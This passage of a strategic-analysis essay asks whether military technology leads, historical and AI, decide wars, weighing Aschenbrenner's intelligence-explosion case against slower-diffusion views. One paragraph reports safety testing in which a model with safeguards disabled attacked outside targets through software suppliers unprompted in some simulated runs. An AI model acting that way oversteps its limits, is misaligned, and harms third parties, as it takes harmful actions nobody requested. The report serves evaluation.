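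The marginal cost was lower. Later V-2s cost between 50,000 and 100,000 marks each, or roughly $6 to $12 per pound at the same exchange rate. Forced labour kept that price artificially low, but the V-2 was probably not a hopelessly expensive way to deliver a ton of explosive. However, a ton of explosive did little damage. The whole campaign delivered about twice the tonnage that American bombers dropped on Tokyo in one night in March 1945, and V-2s often missed their aiming points by several miles.

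The Allies never found a way to intercept the V-2, and Germany kept its monopoly on ballistic missiles until its defeat. The monopoly gave Germany little military advantage because the V-2's warhead was not destructive enough. Ballistic missiles became far more important once they could carry nuclear warheads, but the V-2 could not have lifted the first atomic bombs, which weighed over four tons.

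### The Spanish in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few small cannon. The Mexica, the people who dominated the Aztec Empire, fought with spears, slings, bows and obsidian-edged clubs. They had no steel, guns or horses. In August 1521 Cortés captured their capital, Tenochtitlan, one of the largest cities in the world.

Steel swords and armour, and above all horses, let a few hundred Spaniards survive battles against many times their number. But technology alone does not explain the conquest. The Spaniards entered Tenochtitlan peacefully in November 1519, and the Mexica drove them out on the night of 30 June 1520. In the retreat the Spaniards lost their cannon and several hundred men, probably more than half of those in the city. They had the same kinds of weapons then as in 1521, when they took the city, and more men than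 Cortés had landed with.

Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520. By the time the Spaniards returned, it had killed a large part of the population, perhaps a quarter or more, including the new Mexica ruler, Cuitláhuac. Most of the Spaniards had had the disease as children. Cortés had also gathered many more local allies. About 900 Spaniards took part in the siege of 1521, alongside tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities that resented Mexica rule. Some estimates put the allies at 200,000. They did much of the fighting, filled in canals and carried supplies.

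Smallpox weakened the Spaniards' allies too, killing a leading Tlaxcalan lord among others. The allies seem to have mattered more in the siege itself, because 900 Spaniards could not have surrounded a city of that size. But the Tlaxcalans had fought the Mexica for decades without defeating them, and the Spaniards brought weapons they had lacked. Cortés had thirteen small warships built for the lake around the city, and their guns helped cut off its food and water. Technology probably made the Spaniards valuable enough to lead a coalition that could win.

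The Mexica adapted by driving stakes into the lake bed to trap Spanish ships, digging pits for the horses and fixing captured swords to long poles, but they could not make steel or gunpowder in the time they had. Peoples who kept the Spanish out for longer had more time to learn. The Mapuche of Chile, for example, took up horses in the sixteenth century and remained independent until the nineteenth.

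### Omdurman

On 2 September 1898 an Anglo-Egyptian army of about 26,000 men under Herbert Kitchener fought some 52,000 Sudanese outside Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum. The Sudanese belonged to the Mahdist state, which a religious leader, the Mahdi, had founded in the 1880s. Kitchener had 44 field guns, 20 Maxim machine guns and a flotilla of gunboats carrying more artillery and machine guns. By the end of the morning about 11,000 Mahdists were dead, and Kitchener had lost 48 men.

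Artillery opened fire at almost two miles, followed by rifles and machine guns as the Mahdists advanced across an open plain. Few got within 300 yards of the British infantry. Many carried swords and spears, and their rifles were mostly old ones taken from Egyptian forces. Nearly half of Kitchener's dead came from one British cavalry regiment, which gave up its advantage in firepower by charging with lances and swords.

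The Mahdists' leader, the Khalifa Abdallahi, hurt his side's chances by attacking in daylight. Some of his commanders had wanted to attack at night, when Kitchener's men could not have aimed at long range. The outcome also depended on who used the weapons. In 1883 the Mahdi's followers had destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 men under the British officer William Hicks. That army had field guns and machine guns, but its soldiers were badly trained, demoralised and short of water.

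Kitchener had spent two and a half years moving up the Nile. His campaign cost about £2.35 million, half of which went on railways, including a line across more than 200 miles of desert. Most of that time therefore went on getting modern weapons to the battlefield. The Khalifa had no industry that could make such weapons and no easy way to buy them. Ethiopia did import rifles and artillery, and its army used them to defeat an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. By 1914 all European armies had machine guns, which then helped to produce a stalemate.

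### The Gulf War

In January 1991 a US-led coalition began a war to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Aircraft bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before a ground attack that lasted 100 hours. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, counts 240 deaths among 795,000 coalition troops, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in its rapid victory of 1967 was more than ten times as high. Even the best published prewar forecast overestimated coalition casualties by a factor of three.

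Many people credited the 1991 victory over Iraq to new technology, especially laser-guided bombs and the F-117, a stealth aircraft designed to reflect very little radar energy. *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM*, published by From Balloons to Drones, confirms that most Iraqi radars could not detect stealth aircraft. The United States had laser-guided bombs in Vietnam by 1968 and F-117s in service by 1983, so it had years to build up its forces before it fought Iraq. The F-117 cost about $111 million per aircraft, including development.

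The US General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, was less impressed. Its report *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that a planned F-117 strike had a 41 to 60 percent chance of hitting its target, although the Defense Department had reported that 80 percent of the bombs hit. Manufacturers had promised one bomb per target, but in a sample of targets attacked with the most advanced laser-guided bombs, an average of four were used on each. Guided weapons made up 8 percent of the munitions used and 84 percent of their cost. An unguided bomb cost $649 on average, and a laser-guided one more than $30,000.

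GAO's auditors found no apparent link between a weapon's cost and its performance. *GAO Launches a Dud*, an editorial in the Air Force Association's *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, replied that it was "difficult to imagine worse military advice". The editorial had a point, because GAO acknowledged that the data were too poor for a full comparison and that small targets needed fewer guided bombs than unguided ones. But the F-117's perfect survival record is weaker evidence for stealth than it seems, because the plane flew only at night, when the non-stealthy F-16 and F-111F also had no losses.

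#### Biddle's argument

Stephen Biddle, a defence analyst, argues that neither better technology nor Iraqi incompetence alone can explain the coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War. The US Marines had older tanks than the Army but did not suffer heavier losses. Other armies had fought as badly as Iraq's, yet their opponents had lost more. In his view, each factor magnified the other's effect, because modern weapons let skilled troops punish mistakes far more severely than before.

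His main example is the battle of 73 Easting on 26 February 1991, in which an American cavalry regiment attacked a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The Iraqis had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand didn't stop shells, and it showed the Americans where to aim. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force, so many crews were probably still outside their vehicles, sheltering from air attack. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

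Researchers had reconstructed the battle in a computer model, and Biddle used it to vary the Iraqi errors and the American technology. The thermal sights in the table detect heat and let gunners see through sand and darkness.

| Iraqi errors | Thermal sights | Air supremacy | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning, as in the battle | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| No warning | Yes | Yes | 5 |
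| Poor positions | Yes | Yes | about 2 |
| Neither | Yes | Yes | almost 50 |
| Poor positions | No | Yes | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No | Yes | 16 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No | No | 40 |

In the model, correcting only one of the two Iraqi errors made almost no difference as long as the Americans had all their technology. When the Iraqis corrected both, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles, so fixing errors had something like a threshold effect. American skill mattered as well. When the American regiment arrived in a long, straggling column, it lost more than 25 vehicles even though the Iraqis made both errors.

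#### The replies

Biddle's *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) answers several critics. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that he had generalised from a model of one short battle. He replied that the model was only one of his tests. He had checked claims about air power, for example, against histories of the whole war, including a detailed survey that the Air Force had commissioned.

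According to the commentary, the software gave Iraqi soldiers American standards of skill apart from the two errors. The row with neither error therefore represents American-quality troops in Iraqi vehicles, a standard few countries could match.

Mahnken and Watts gave more credit to air power, which they thought had left Iraqi forces blind and unable to move. Biddle answered that Iraq moved about five divisions into the path of the main American attack after the ground war began. He also noted that Iraqi troops had fought almost as badly against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air.

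The political scientist Daryl Press argued that either technology or skill alone could produce a one-sided victory. He cited Burqan, where Marines with older equipment defeated an Iraqi attack without loss, and Wadi al-Batin, where he thought American tanks were nearly invulnerable even at short range. Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were defending, and defenders usually lose less than attackers. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than 11 hits, yet destroyed four American tanks. More accurate gunners could have done much more damage. Biddle also pointed to the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, where a skilled resident force with Iraqi-type equipment regularly beat visiting units with the latest tanks. This is useful evidence against Press, though the resident force knew the ground much better than its visitors.

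In *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, Press (2001) called air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" for victory. He attributed the victory to the training and equipment of American and British ground troops and to Iraq's poor timing in invading Kuwait.

Press and Biddle are partly answering different questions. Press asks why the coalition won so easily, and he is probably right that it would have won with older weapons or less skilled troops. Biddle's explanation of why it lost so few people is more convincing, and it is also more useful for judging what the same weapons would do against a better opponent. Mueller complains in *The Perfect Enemy* that American analysts tend to ignore the enemy when they assess a war. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's commander, credited weapons, technology, training, troop quality and Saudi support without mentioning the Iraqis.

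Biddle suspects that the result of the Gulf War would have been much the same if Iraq had owned American equipment and used it as badly as its own. If so, a rival that copies the weapons must also learn to use them well. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) finds that Chinese military writings on the war mention better training, but their main lesson is that the different services must fight together.

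#### What the victory decided

The war freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. War on the Rocks praises the United States for its restraint in stopping there. The air campaign was also limited by intelligence, since precise bombs could not destroy targets that nobody had found. Harmon's committee would have recognised this weakness from its study of Soviet atomic plants in 1949. According to GAO, American intelligence had identified less than 15 percent of Iraq's nuclear-related sites before the bombing ended, and pilots had no confirmed kills of mobile missile launchers.

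Other countries took a long time to respond to American stealth aircraft. A Serbian crew shot down an F-117 in 1999 with a Soviet missile system designed decades earlier, and China put its own stealth fighter into service in 2017, 34 years after the F-117 entered service.

### Where an advantage decided a war

| Case | Size of the jump | Cost | Scaling time | Rival's response | What it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
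| Needle gun, 1866 | At least three times the rate of fire | Spread over 25 years | About 25 years | France adopted a better rifle 8 weeks after Königgrätz | Helped win the war with Austria |
| Chassepot, 1870 | Twice the range | About a million rifles | 4 years | German artillery countered it within weeks | Nothing |
| *Dreadnought*, 1906 | Twice the heavy guns firing to one side | £1.78 million a ship | 14 months for one ship, years for a fleet | Germany matched it in 34 months | Nothing |
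| Chlorine, 1915 | First large lethal gas attack | Low | A few months | Masks in days, British gas in 5 months | Nothing |
| V-2, 1944 | First long-range ballistic missile | $500 million | 23 months from first flight to first use | No interception before Germany's defeat | Nothing |
| Spanish in Mexico, 1519–21 | Steel, guns and horses against none | A private expedition | Weapons already existed | Partial adaptation | Fall of Tenochtitlan, with allies and disease |
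| Omdurman, 1898 | Machine guns and artillery against mostly swords, spears and old rifles | £2.35 million for the campaign | 2½ years to reach the battlefield | None in time | End of Mahdist rule |
| Gulf War, 1991 | Stealth, thermal sights and guided bombs | $111 million per F-117, over $30,000 per laser-guided bomb | Decades, plus nearly 6 months to deploy | First F-117 shot down after 8 years | Liberation of Kuwait at very low cost in lives |

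In each case where the technology helped decide a war, the state that had it put enough of it in place before the opponent could adapt. The needle gun and the weapons used in the 1991 Gulf War had been in production for years before the fighting started. By contrast, Germany had enough gas at Ypres for only one stretch of the front and few troops to advance behind it, and Britain had a single dreadnought for much of the time it was ahead of other navies.

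The losing side also could not field a response before the war ended. Austria could have built breech-loaders, and within about a year it was converting its old rifles to them, but it lost the war in seven weeks. The Mexica and the Mahdists had no industry that could make their enemies' weapons. A response did not have to copy the new weapon. A wet cloth did much to reduce the effects of chlorine gas, and in 1870 Prussia's better cannon outweighed France's better rifles.

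The opponent usually fought in a way that made the new weapon more effective, as the Austrians did with their bayonet charges and the Khalifa with his daylight attack. The winner also had an army or allies that could take ground, and other strengths such as railways, training or numbers. The United States had this kind of support for the atomic bomb against Japan, but not against the Soviet Union.

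The size of a technical improvement is a poor predictor of its effect on a war. The needle gun was only modestly better on most measures and was worse than its rival at long range, yet it did more to decide a war than the V-2, which nobody could intercept. High cost was not a common feature of these technologies. It can slow imitators, but the V-2's cost mainly hurt Germany.

A brief lead could still have lasting effects. Prussia's advantage in rifles was gone within four years, but Austria never regained its position in Germany. The lead lasted long enough because Prussia used it for one short war and then made peace.

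### The trouble with famous cases

People remember weapons that seem to have won wars, which makes new weapons look more decisive than they are. Suppose 100 new weapons each brought a large technical improvement, and 10 of them led to a quick victory. If writers remember all 10 but only 10 of the other 90, half of the remembered cases will be decisive, although the true rate is one in ten.

The seven cases here include several failures, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because these failures are well known. Any such list is unlikely to include a weapon that an army tried once and dropped, or a war that the better-equipped side won for reasons unrelated to its equipment. It is also easy to find errors in an army that lost. The Prussian Guard's attack at St Privat was as reckless as anything the Austrians did in 1866, but it gets less blame because the Germans won. With so few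 cases and so many possible causes, the recurring features are hypotheses to test elsewhere. Howard, in *How Much Can Technology Change Warfare?*, thinks military professionals are unwise to look to history for lessons at all, which seems too strict if the lessons are this tentative.

A fairer sample would choose weapons by the size of their technical advance before looking at what happened next. AI Impacts' study of discontinuities comes closer, because its researchers were not looking for victories. Their selection still favoured famous technologies, since AI Impacts (2019) started with about ninety suggestions, many of them answers to questions posted on Facebook and Quora. Three of the ten events that produced its large, robust discontinuities involved weapons: the Paris Gun, the atomic bomb and the intercontinental ballistic missile. The Paris Gun shelled Paris from about 75 miles away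 in 1918, killing some 250 people, but did not change the course of the war. Nobody has used an intercontinental missile to deliver a nuclear weapon in war, and historians still disagree about how much the atomic bomb contributed to Japan's surrender.

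## Whether advanced AI has the features that mattered

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case that AI could give one state the kind of dominance that the atomic bomb never gave the United States. His argument is in two chapters of *Situational Awareness*, "From AGI to Superintelligence" and "The Free World Must Prevail". Lawfare notes that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same ideas. This doesn't make his premises wrong, but it is a reason to check them carefully.

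### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's first premise is that AI will automate AI research before it automates most other work. AI researchers read papers, think of ideas, test them on computers and interpret the results, so AI could do the job without robots or a laboratory. He thinks AI could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027, though the hardest parts of the job might take another year or two.

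Aschenbrenner estimates that a company could then run about 100 million automated researchers, compared with the few hundred human researchers at a leading AI company when he wrote. He assumes the company has tens of millions of processors that each rent for about $1 an hour, and that $1 buys 33,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The processors would then produce about a trillion tokens an hour, which equals the output of nearly 200 million people if a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute. He roughly halves that number because he sets aside half the processors for experiments.

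His second premise is that an intelligence explosion would follow. He estimates that better algorithms had been cutting the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. He expects automated researchers to fit a decade of this progress, a 100,000-fold gain, into a year or less. Because they would share limited computing power for their experiments, he doesn't expect a million times more labour to make research a million times faster, but a tenfold speed-up is enough for his argument.

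Aschenbrenner also considers whether ideas would become too hard to find. At the rate he gives, algorithms improved about a hundredfold in four years, while a leading company's research effort grew perhaps tenfold. If the next hundredfold gain also takes a tenfold increase in effort, the improved AI can more than supply it. He gives more weight to an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asks why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to the leading models if research effort is so valuable. One likely answer is that they lack computing power, which could also hold back 100 million automated researchers.

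The third premise is about military advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. He expects AI to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of normal progress, but a lead of three months would equal only two and a half years.

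The Gulf War therefore can't support his claim that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. For that, he argues that AI might cross a threshold within a few months, from roughly human-level to far better than people, and that the first systems past it might disable an enemy's forces by hacking, even before such systems were widely deployed. The Gulf War is also a weaker precedent than he suggests, because the coalition's low losses were partly due to Iraqi mistakes and the coalition had spent years building its weapons.

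Aschenbrenner compares human-level AI to the atomic bomb and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb. He describes the atomic bomb as "a more efficient bombing campaign", which fits the costs of 1945 fairly well. But the hydrogen bomb comparison weakens his argument, because the United States had a lead of about 20 months in usable hydrogen bombs and still could not dictate to the Soviet Union.

He is least confident that rivals would stay behind. He thinks China can make adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States, and steal either the algorithms or the model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so copying them copies the model. He therefore expects a comfortable American lead only if AI companies greatly improve their security.

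Finally, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to impose safety rules on other countries, and to be able to pause for perhaps six months during an intelligence explosion to make its own systems safe. These aims conflict, since a six-month pause would let rivals come six months closer. He recognises that a country only two months ahead would have no time to spare for safety.

### AI as a general-purpose technology

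The political scientist Jeffrey Ding expects AI to change the military balance much more slowly. He and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* (2023) that AI is more like electricity than nuclear weapons. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, which means that it has many uses and its benefits come gradually as people adapt other things to it. Such a technology strengthens an army through many small improvements in communications, logistics, and weapons, and by making the factories that supply the army more productive.

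Ding and Dafoe test this on Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. Russia had some excellent electrical specialists, and its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War. But it had too few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies of its own. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse code machines. The Germans could read its communications and took 100,000 Russian prisoners.

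Russia was also poorer than Britain, which could explain the gap in electrification, so Ding and Dafoe also compare the two countries' submarines, which needed a much narrower group of skilled people. Russia came closer to keeping up there. In the Baltic, one class of Russian submarines sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 in total. This makes general poverty a less likely explanation, although two technologies and two countries are a small sample.

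Ding and Dafoe think that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They expect AI to favour armies that can draw on a large pool of ordinary AI engineers, and so perhaps to reinforce the existing balance of power. Ding told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that it was still "very early days" for AI's use in armies and economies. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI widely, partly because many Chinese companies still don't use cloud computing. He told The Wire China that being first to invent may matter most for something like a new drug, but that for a general-purpose technology the ability to spread it always matters more.

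Ding's theory therefore allows for a large and lasting American advantage. It would build up over decades, without a short period in which one state could dictate to the rest.

The 2050s date is the weakest part of the theory. Ding and Dafoe themselves cite evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have taken less time to raise productivity, and they acknowledge that AI differs from electricity because some AI systems can act on their own. AI might also help engineers redesign factories, which electricity could not do.

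So far, AI companies have adopted AI much faster than other firms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily use of AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

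### Would anyone notice a threshold?

In July 1945, the Trinity test showed that the United States could build a working atomic bomb. An intelligence explosion might have no equivalent moment. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note from a group that tests AI systems, says that people don't even agree on what recursive self-improvement means. Some use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, which already happens. Others reserve it for growth that keeps speeding up, or for AI that improves itself without human help.

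There could be a threshold even if no visible event marks it. American analysts missed the start of Kurchatov's first reactor, for example. But without a clear signal, the leading state might not know that it had a decisive advantage, and a rival might not realize it was running out of time.

Scores on individual tests can make AI progress look abrupt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was 0.5 percent in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent on the same day with software that used memory features designed by OpenAI. Part of any such jump in scores may therefore come from the software used with the model.

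The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen much more steadily. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in Epoch's September 2026 results. At the earlier rate, that 17-point gain would have taken about two years instead of one. By the method AI Impacts used for the atomic bomb, this is a discontinuity of about one year.

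Epoch AI warns that companies can train their models to do well on particular tests, and that the index's old scores may shift as new data arrive. But a steady trend in the index and a sudden jump on one test can both be accurate. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the AI must get every one right. If it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it will complete the task about once in 90 attempts. At 98 percent, it will complete the task two times in three.

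Breaking into a well-defended computer network also takes many steps, so an AI could go from nearly useless to dangerous at it while its general ability improved at the usual rate. Each such threshold would apply to a single task, but a decisive advantage would probably require crossing many of them before rivals did.

### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

An intelligence explosion would involve a more general threshold. Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find still better algorithms. They multiply three quantities:

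**return to research × extra research from more capable AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1**

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. The product resembles the multiplication factor in a chain reaction, but AI still improves when it is below 1, though more slowly unless companies add researchers or computers. A company halfway to the threshold still has a valuable AI system, unlike a country with half a critical mass.

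Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithms and research inputs both seem to have been growing about threefold a year. They put the third quantity at 6.5, which means a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points to the Epoch index. The product then exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

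They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive, which is 9 percent a point when compounded over 16 points. To meet the condition, the staff would have to be roughly ten times as productive.

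The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it is self-reported. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply at most about 4 percent per point. But published estimates of algorithmic progress go up to tenfold a year. If that figure is right and research inputs still grew only threefold, the required gain falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. The calculation is too uncertain to show which side of the threshold AI is on, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as very rough.

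They also think the gain per point has been rising. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each engineer's daily output of finished code rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic compared AI and human choices about what to do next in a research project, the AI made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress, so more code evidently doesn't bring a proportional increase in discoveries.

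One possible reason is that AI speeds up only part of the work. If two processes each use half the computing power, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit and leaves the rest.

A METR experiment supports this view. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a late record, but they made only small contributions. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each one-percent gain, so few easy improvements were left for anyone.

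METR still says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think such an acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow areas where a computer can check the answers, such as programming and mathematics. If so, Aschenbrenner could be right about AI research while Ding is right about most of the economy and the armed forces.

### The cost of competing

AI now costs far more than the Manhattan Project did. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, mostly in data centres and their equipment. This is a little over 2 percent of American GDP, compared with 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project in its peak year. At that rate, the four companies would spend the project's entire inflation-adjusted cost every two and a half weeks.

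The comparison is rough, because it includes some spending on ordinary cloud services and data centres abroad, and leaves out other companies. More importantly, a rival could build one advanced model without most of this spending, much of which pays for serving customers.

A follower might also be able to skip some of the pioneer's research. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 10 percent of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models. Most of the rest went into experiments, and a rival that learns which ones worked doesn't have to repeat the failures. But Chinese AI companies seem to divide their computing similarly, so followers apparently still do a lot of their own experimenting.

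Customers also help pay for AI, whereas the atomic bomb had no commercial customers. Horowitz's theory of how weapons spread would therefore predict more competitors than the total cost alone suggests. The high cost still excludes most countries, but no single company or government has a monopoly.

Government programmes have added little to the total so far. The Genesis Mission began in November 2025 with no new money. That December, the Energy Department announced about $320 million in early funding, roughly what the four companies would spend in four hours at their 2026 rate. The mission is more useful for providing things companies cannot easily buy, including scientific data from decades of federal research and access to the national laboratories. Some of those laboratories design nuclear weapons, so the programme could also make it easier to use advanced AI in classified work.

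But the Genesis Mission does not put the leading AI companies under government control, so an American lead in AI still belongs mostly to private companies. The government would have to persuade or compel them to cooperate before it could turn that lead into military power.

### Copies, factories and armies

Once a company has trained a model, it can copy the weights quickly. Each running copy needs processors, but companies have already installed millions of them for their customers. In an emergency, a government could perhaps redirect many of these processors within weeks, whereas the United States had no such reserve of plutonium in 1945.

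Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better software alone could make AI dramatically more capable on existing hardware. Such progress would not depend on building new factories. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it, and some new algorithms may help only when companies use them to train much larger models.

Computing power also depends on electricity, construction and public consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that global AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. But they also report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

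Turning AI into physical weapons would take longer. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve robotics and eventually run factories that build more factories. But he says robots might cause "a few years of delay", because engineers have to test them in the real world and build the first ones by ordinary means. If the leader is only months ahead, rivals may have similar AI before its robot army is ready. An army would also need to train its people and change how it fights, which Ding expects to be slow.

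A short lead could still matter for weapons that are mostly software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic had given selected partners early access so they could find and fix weaknesses before the model's public release. A government that wanted to attack might have kept the same discoveries secret.

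Once defenders know about a vulnerability, they can usually fix it everywhere with a software update, although many are slow to install updates. A stock of secret vulnerabilities therefore loses value as other people's AI finds the same ones. An attacker could do great damage before the vulnerabilities are fixed, but turning that damage into lasting control is much harder, particularly if the victim has forces that still work without the affected computers.

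Suppose rivals can match the leader's model in four months. If new weapons take three years to build, rivals will have matched the model long before the leader can use them. But if a cyberattack takes one month to prepare, the leader has about three months to launch it, provided rivals have no other way to stop or deter the attack.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Leading AI models do not keep their lead for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch index for about a year until February 2024, and that the top model had changed 17 times since then. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at just over three months.

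These figures measure how long individual models stay in the lead. A company's lead may last longer, because it can replace its own leading model with another. The lead can also pass between two American companies without bringing China any closer. The seven-week figure shows intense competition, but it is of little use for estimating how far one country is behind another.

Anyone can download open-weight models, which have recently been about four months behind the best closed models. A rival state with the computers to run them therefore need not fall much further behind than that in publicly known models. The real gap could be wider if open models do better on tests than in practice, or if a leading company keeps its best model secret.

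Tests of AI capability give some idea of how much a lead of a few months matters. The UK AI Security Institute estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the length of task AI can complete with 80 percent reliability on METR's software tests doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, a model with a four-month lead could handle tasks nearly twice as long as its rival could, and the rival would reach the same level four months later.

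Some abilities change faster than that. In September 2026, The Next Web reported the institute's tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked outside targets through their software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol, from a generation OpenAI launched in July, did so in 6.3 percent. The result partly reflects what the models tend to do as well as what they can do, but it suggests that being one generation ahead could bring a large but brief advantage in a particular kind of attack.

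#### If progress accelerates

A short lag is less reassuring if AI starts to improve much faster. The table shows how many points on the Epoch index a lead of a given length represents, at the recent rate of 15 points a year and at ten times that rate.

| Lead | Gap at the recent pace | Gap at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 2 points | 20 points |
| 4 months | 5 points | 50 points |

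The best score rose by about 41 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At ten times that pace, a four-month lead would be worth more than three years of recent progress. This is the strongest reason to take Aschenbrenner's claim about months seriously. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that small differences in technical skill between companies or states could turn into large differences in power.

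For that gap to open, the leader must keep accelerating for months. If it soon runs short of computing power or good data, the follower can go through the same acceleration four months later and close most of the gap. The leader would gain a lasting advantage only by moving on to something the follower could not copy, or by stopping the follower in the meantime.

#### If companies secure their weights

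Better security would probably lengthen the lag. Aschenbrenner thinks American algorithmic secrets could become worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, that advantage would equal about 15 to 30 points on the Epoch index, or one to two years of progress at the recent pace. A lead of that length is within the range Aschenbrenner considers decisive.

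However, security would not stop rivals from making the same discoveries themselves. They would know from the leader's products what was possible, as the Soviet Union knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work. Some companies also publish their models' weights, which security at other laboratories cannot prevent. To keep a lead of a year or two, the United States would have to persuade or force all the leading companies within its reach to guard their work, and Chinese companies would have to be unable to reach the same level on their own.

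Computing power may prove harder to copy than algorithms. A thief can take a model's weights in one attack, but would still need enough processors to run millions of copies and train a successor. In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged that Huawei's AI chips gave two to three times less performance for the money than equivalent Nvidia chips. Ding told Wang that Huawei's chips had often fallen short of the company's claims, but that American export controls remove Nvidia, Huawei's main competitor in China, and so give Huawei customers and money to improve. Limits on chip exports could therefore extend the American lead for some years while helping to build the Chinese chip industry that eventually ends it.

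## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

In 1945 no rival could answer an American atomic attack with one of its own. A state that pulled ahead in AI today would face rivals with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016) argues that neither superpower had any real chance of disarming the other after the mid-1960s. By then each had so many weapons, on so many kinds of launcher, that some were almost certain to survive.

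Russia and China already have nuclear deterrents, so a state that led in AI would have no usable military advantage over them until it found a way to stop them from retaliating.

### Dominance above and below the nuclear level

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two military advantages that AI might give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its opponents in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. It might have far better drones, or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or shooting down every missile.

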